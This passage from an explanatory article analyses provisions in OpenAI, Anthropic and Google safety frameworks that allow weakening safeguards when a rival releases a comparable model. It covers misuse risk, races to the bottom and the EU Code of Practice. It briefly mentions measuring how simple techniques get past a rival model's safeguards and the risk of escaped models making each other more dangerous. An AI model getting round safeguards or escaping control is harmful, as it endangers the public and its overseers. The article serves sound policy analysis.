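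None of these ratings is "high", so neither report would have triggered the extra disclosures. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", which leaves Anthropic a lot of room to decide where "high" begins. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for this one.

### What a developer would have to know about its rival

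According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to relax its safeguards has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the same threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would establish any of these things.

A developer could easily overestimate a rival's model. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, even with full access to it. A developer assessing a rival's model might have only a press release or a system card, which may exaggerate the model's capabilities or rely on tests that are not comparable. Companies can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a rival that has weakened its safeguards may not want to cooperate.

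A developer could also underestimate a rival's safeguards, because some are confidential and others don't show in the model's answers. An outsider who gets a dangerous answer may not realise that the company's monitoring would have led to a ban the next day. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

Comparison with a rival's model is easier and more reliable when the model is open-weight than when it is closed. Researchers at Anthropic measured how often simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run it on their own machines.

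A developer is more likely to relax its safeguards if it overestimates the rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, and competitive pressure makes both errors more tempting. Even an unbiased developer that was 80% sure of each of the three facts would be right about all three only about half the time, if its errors were independent.

### Would attackers simply switch?

Even if the developer is right about the rival, relaxing safeguards leaves misuse risk unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three: attackers know about the rival's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. How likely each condition is to hold depends on the attacker.

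Novices may not know which model is the least protected. Many would try the most famous chatbot and give up if it refused. A well-resourced group can test every model on the market, so it will probably find the least protected one. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, which is good for accountability, but the announcement would also reveal to novices that a rival's model is poorly protected and that OpenAI's own has become easier to misuse.

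Switching to a rival's model can also be harder for novices. Moving from one website to another is easy, but running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill that many novices lack. A well-resourced group can hire someone to run it.

Suppose 30% of novices know about the rival's unprotected model and can use it, while all of them could use the careful company's model if it had no safeguards. With the safeguards, the average chance of success is 3.1% (30% of novices at 8%, and the rest at 1%). If the company removes them because the rival's model is "already available", the average rises to 8%, which means the safeguards were preventing nearly 5 successful attacks in every hundred attempts.

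For a well-resourced group, the condition about combining models is the most likely to fail. Two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths, so the group could use one to design an experiment and the other to work out why it failed. It could also put harmless-looking technical questions to a model that refuses malicious requests, and openly malicious ones to a model that answers them. If the group has a 20% chance of success with the rival's model and 24% with both, relaxing the safeguards adds 4 percentage points, even though the group already knew about the rival's model and could use it freely. Novices might benefit from a second model too, since they would know that at least one answer was wrong if the two models disagreed.

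The argument for relaxing safeguards is weaker still for harms that nobody intends. Williams and colleagues give the example of models that worsen users' mental health, which do more harm as more people are exposed. If a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has another 90 million, lowering the careful company's standards to match would raise the number of people exposed from 10 million to 100 million. They also note that if two models each have a 1% chance of causing loss of control, the total probability is roughly double that of one model alone, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

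### How one careless developer could lower everyone's safeguards

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Four of them block 99% of dangerous requests, and the fifth blocks 20%. If the four careful companies all had OpenAI's provision, each could argue for lowering its figure to just above 20%, since the fifth company's model was already available. If all four did this in the same month, five models would be poorly protected instead of one, including whichever model novices know best.

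Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. They also expect a slower version, in which many small relaxations add up.

A race to lower safeguards could begin before the careless company has released anything. OpenAI's provision applies once a rival has developed a dangerous model, and Anthropic's 2024 exception applied to a rival that was "on track" to pass a threshold. Two companies could therefore each lower their safeguards because of rumours about the other. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than its rival, but Anthropic's exception had no such requirement.

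A company may also have helped to create the rival model it cites to justify relaxing its safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discusses in the August report how its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers use Claude in their own research, and some train models on large numbers of Claude's answers. A model trained this way could gain some of Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If Anthropic then treated that model as part of the baseline, it would be using the effects of its own release as a reason to worry less about the next one.

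Other industries rarely accept this kind of comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find similar reasoning used occasionally in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a common virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

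Courts might not accept this argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A company that had recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them would have an especially weak defence, because it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

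### The case against acting alone

Anthropic replies that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to improve its safety measures and others continue without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models, and perhaps its influence on regulation. Anthropic writes that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI similarly argues that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google wrote in 2025 that its security recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them.

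This argument is much stronger for some measures than for others. A company that stopped development for a year could lose its position while rivals reached the same abilities anyway. Filtering questions about biological weapons is a much smaller burden, and it protects against everyone who would have used that company's model and not found another. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction in its current policy. It plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it makes no unconditional promise to pause. Williams and colleagues note that safeguards can also bring commercial benefits, such as customers' trust and early preparation for regulation.

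The reply also assumes that the world is better off with the careful company at the frontier. Anthropic argued this in both Risk Reports, citing in August its safety research, its support for some AI laws and its limited release of Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but writes, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this". This lack of objectivity is a good reason to require approval from someone other than the chief executive, though the Board and the Trust are still part of the company's governance.

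If no company can realistically act alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Anthropic agrees and recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It treats safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, separately from security mitigations, which protect the model against theft. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, on security, as apparently allowing a developer to compare its model with open-weight ones. They found it less clear whether the Code allows this comparison for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so their uncertainty probably comes from the Code's wording rather than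 unfamiliarity with it.

The availability of a comparable open-weight model is a better reason to relax security around a model's weights than to relax its safety mitigations. Someone capable of stealing the weights almost certainly knows about open-weight models and can run them, so they gain little from stealing a model that is no better. Safety mitigations also protect against novices, who may not know about the open-weight model or be able to use it.

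Google's 2025 provision was broader than the one Williams and colleagues found in the Code, because it covered comparisons with any publicly available model that had weaker security. Commitment 6, as they read it, would not cover a developer that relaxed its security because a closed rival was badly protected.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the Code. OpenAI states there that it will not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes no exception for a rival's release. The Preparedness Framework could therefore permit an adjustment that the governance framework rules out, unless OpenAI decided that a rival's model also changed how much risk was acceptable.
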